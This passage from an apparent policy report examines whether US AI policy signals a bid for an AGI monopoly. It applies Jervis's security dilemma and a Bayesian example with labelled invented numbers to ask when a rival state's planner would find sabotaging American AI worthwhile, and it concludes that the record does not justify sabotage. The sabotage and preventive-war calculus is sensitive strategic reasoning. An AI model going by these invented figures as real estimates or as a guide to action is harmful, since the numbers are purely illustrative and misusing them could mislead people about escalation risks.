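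Most of the language was meant for a domestic audience. The commission wanted Congress to fund a program, Trump wants voters to think he is winning, and companies want investors to believe that a lead will last. A foreign planner may know all this and still worry. If the argument persuades Congress, the program may be funded, and rivals would have to deal with it whatever the argument's original purpose. A president who has told voters that there is no second place may find it awkward to accept parity, so he can limit his own options without meaning to. Amodei of Anthropic has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", and claims like this can attract capital that pays for data centres.

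The planner also answers to superiors, who will blame him for the disaster if he dismisses a real bid as election talk. If he raises a false alarm, his department will probably just get a bigger budget.

### The security dilemma

Two governments can frighten each other badly even if neither wants to dominate. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explains that when a state makes itself safer, for example by building up its army, its neighbour becomes less safe and builds up its own army, which seems to confirm the first state's fears. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* calls this the "spiral model", in which states that seek only security end up competing as though they wanted conquest.

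According to Jervis, the security dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack, and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. Building a fortress alarms neighbours less than buying tanks, because a fortress can't be used to invade them. AI mostly fails the second condition, because its defensive and offensive uses look alike. A country can use the same chips to find weaknesses in its own networks or in a rival's, and a model that helps engineers design a fusion device could help others design a missile. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that nuclear rivals could count each other's missiles, while progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters. She considers the long, uncertain period before AGI more dangerous than its arrival.

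Jervis also expects less cooperation when a state would lose a lot by trusting a rival that cheated. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about superintelligence, the state could lose nearly everything, so even a government that thought the Americans were probably harmless might not want to risk trusting them.

### An example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented to show how a planner could reason from the evidence. They are not estimates of what any government believes.

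Suppose the planner starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance of an American monopoly bid. He then hears a lot of talk about dominance. He thinks he would hear it with probability 0.95 if there were a bid, and with probability 0.70 if there were not, since politicians talk like this anyway. Bayes' rule gives his new belief:

(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.19 / 0.75 ≈ 25%

So the language moves him by five percentage points. Now suppose that his intelligence service had instead found a funded, secret AGI project. He thinks it would find one with probability 0.60 if there were a bid and 0.05 if there were not:

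(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 75%

The project is much better evidence of a bid for monopoly than the language is. The project is 12 times as likely if the US is making such a bid as if it isn't, while the language is only about 1.4 times as likely.

If the planner hears the language, looks for the project and doesn't find it, his belief falls to 12.5%, lower than where he began. Finding nothing is this reassuring only if the search is thorough, and Arnold's objection applies here. If the service would find a real project only one time in ten, finding nothing leaves his belief at about 24%, and he has learned almost nothing from the search.

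Speeches from one administration are not independent evidence, because they repeat the same policy and often the same phrases. After hearing the first, the planner learns very little from the eighth. If he mistakenly treats each one as new evidence of the same strength, eight speeches will raise his estimate from 20% to 74%, nearly as far as discovering the secret project would.

He also has to decide whether to wait or sabotage. Suppose sabotage is certain to work, but he loses 3 units through retaliation and lost trade. If he waits, he loses 10 to an unopposed American monopoly if there is a bid, and nothing if there isn't. If he puts the chance of a bid at 30%, his average loss from waiting is 3, the same as from sabotage, so above 30% he should sabotage. On these numbers, the secret project justifies sabotage but the language does not.

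If the monopoly would cost 20, however, the threshold drops to 15%. His starting belief is already above that, so he would sabotage before hearing a single speech. The threshold also depends on whether sabotage works:

| Cost of an unopposed monopoly | Chance that sabotage works | Sabotage pays if belief is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Certain | 30% |
| 20 | Certain | 15% |
| 10 | One in two | 60% |
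| 20 | One in two | 30% |

How much a monopoly would harm a rival matters more here than anything American politicians say, which is why the argument over nuclear deterrence is so important. James Fearon's chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues implies that the harm to a nuclear-armed state would be fairly small, because the state could still answer threats to its vital interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja imply that the harm would be very great, and they suspect that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

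A planner who acts on a 25% belief will also be wrong three times out of four. A value of 3 for the harm from sabotage is far too low if sabotage could lead to a war with the United States.

The example leaves out the options between waiting and sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop counters to AI-enabled weapons, instead of trying to win the race. China could adopt the same strategy. Suppose that spending 1 on such measures would reduce the damage from a monopoly from 20 to 5. At a belief of 25%, the planner's average loss, including the 1 spent, would be 2.25, against 3 for sabotage and 5 for doing nothing. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the two countries combine resilience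 with mutual restraint and assurances. Karl Mueller, in the Kreps collection, raises the possibility that Beijing might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what it could, and aim to put the technology to better use, a plan that sabotage would hinder.

### The four questions applied

The table assesses the main American moves against the four questions from the start of the report, which cover exclusive possession, AGI, means and denial.

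| Move | Exclusive possession? | AGI? | Authority, money, computing, secrecy? | Stops rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal, 2024 | Not as written; it wanted to be first | Yes | None; Congress did not act on it | Only through a separate recommendation on limiting China's development |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | "Unchallenged" in the preface; market share in the measures | Not mentioned | No money or authority of its own; relies on companies | Partly, through computing and chipmaking controls |
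| Genesis Mission, 2025–26 | No; 342 institutions take part | No; science | Valid order, small budget, large computers, some classified work | Barely; it keeps rivals off one platform |
| Chip controls, 2022–26 | Mixed; from "as large of a lead as possible" to not being overtaken | No; chips for any use | Strong legal authority; no program to build AI | Yes, but with large sales and gaps |

No row has a yes in every column. Taken one at a time, none of these is a monopoly bid.

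### Read together

A suspicious planner would answer that nobody makes a monopoly bid in a single document, so he would consider US actions together. The commission named the goal, and private companies are pursuing it with their own money. The Action Plan gets them power and building permits. The Energy Department is getting large computers of its own, and the Pentagon has asked for far more. Chip controls slow down the only country likely to catch up. On this reading, Washington doesn't need an AGI program because private companies are already trying to build AGI.

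The companies make this reading hard to dismiss. A government doesn't have to own a laboratory to benefit from it, and it can take control after the expensive research is done. American officials already have some of the tools, such as rules that put defense orders first and a voluntary arrangement under which companies disclose their models. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most leading AI companies are planning for a recursion. If one of them succeeded, the United States might become the only country with superintelligence without any official having decided that it should, and a rival's deterrent would be no safer than if the government had planned it.

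But the companies are also the best reason to doubt that there is one plan. Six of the largest compete with each other, sell to foreign customers and set their own release dates. Hendrycks and Khoja described security at most laboratories in 2025 as so lax that a capable state could get at their secrets. A government that meant to keep decisive AI to itself would presumably have secured the laboratories first. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could control AGI built by a private laboratory. A lack of control would make a deliberate bid less likely, but it would hardly be comforting. Kreps worries that a corporate misstep could cause an escalation that no government wanted.

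The other evidence doesn't look much like a single plan either. It comes from two administrations, a Congress that turned down most of the money and a commission that cannot give orders. The White House encourages companies to publish models that anyone in China can download, and officials abolished the only export control on model weights. If, to use invented numbers again, large chip sales had a probability of 0.10 under a monopoly bid and 0.50 without one, seeing them would lower a planner's estimate of the chance of a bid from 25% to about 6%. The November rule and Nvidia's halt would raise that estimate somewhat, but both came after hundreds of thousands of approvals.

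Someone determined to see one plan can explain all of this away by saying that the sales are a trap to keep China dependent, the open models are bait, and Congress is only pretending to be stingy. But if he would expect both sales and restrictions under a bid for monopoly, he can't use either as evidence of whether there is one, and he is left with the belief he started with.

On the record up to November 2026, a rival would be justified in thinking that Washington wants a lead, preferably a large one, but not in inferring that the US government is bidding for monopoly, and still less in sabotaging American AI because of the language. It should worry more that a private laboratory could achieve a monopoly first and the government could then decide to keep it. To guard against that, the rival should watch the laboratories and make its own deterrent harder to disable, and it can do both without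 guessing what Trump means by dominance.

### What would change the verdict

Some acts would be hard to explain unless the government wanted sole possession:

- Congress or the Pentagon funds an AGI program on the scale of tens of billions of dollars a year, with contracts that forbid the companies to sell the result to anyone else.
- The government gives AGI training runs the DX rating.
- Officials take custody of a leading company's model weights, or stop it from releasing its best models even to allies while training continues.
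- Washington ends all sales and rentals of advanced chips to China and keeps this up for several years, while also persuading the Dutch and Japanese to cut off chipmaking machines.
- Leading researchers stop publishing and changing jobs. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him of a bomb.

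Any one of these could have an innocent explanation. For instance, a company might hold back a model because it is dangerous, and researchers might go quiet to protect trade secrets. But the first combined with either the third or the fourth would be very hard to explain as the pursuit of a lead.

Acts meant to show that the United States is not seeking a monopoly would also have to involve some sacrifice, because a promise not to seek one is as easy to make as a boast about dominance. In Fearon's terms, the United States could tie its hands with a treaty or a law requiring it to give notice before starting a recursion, so that breaking the promise would be a public scandal. It could also accept checks on where its chips are and what its largest data centres are doing, which Hendrycks and Khoja hope AI tools will make less intrusive. Both steps would slow its work somewhat and reveal some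 secrets, which a government planning a monopoly would be reluctant to accept.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Kreps collection, make the less ambitious proposal that leading states and companies agree on standards to make military AI look different from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that outsiders can verify. This would turn Jervis's second condition into policy. The standards wouldn't limit how capable anyone's AI becomes, and a civilian model might still be decisive, but planners in Beijing would have fewer facilities to worry about.
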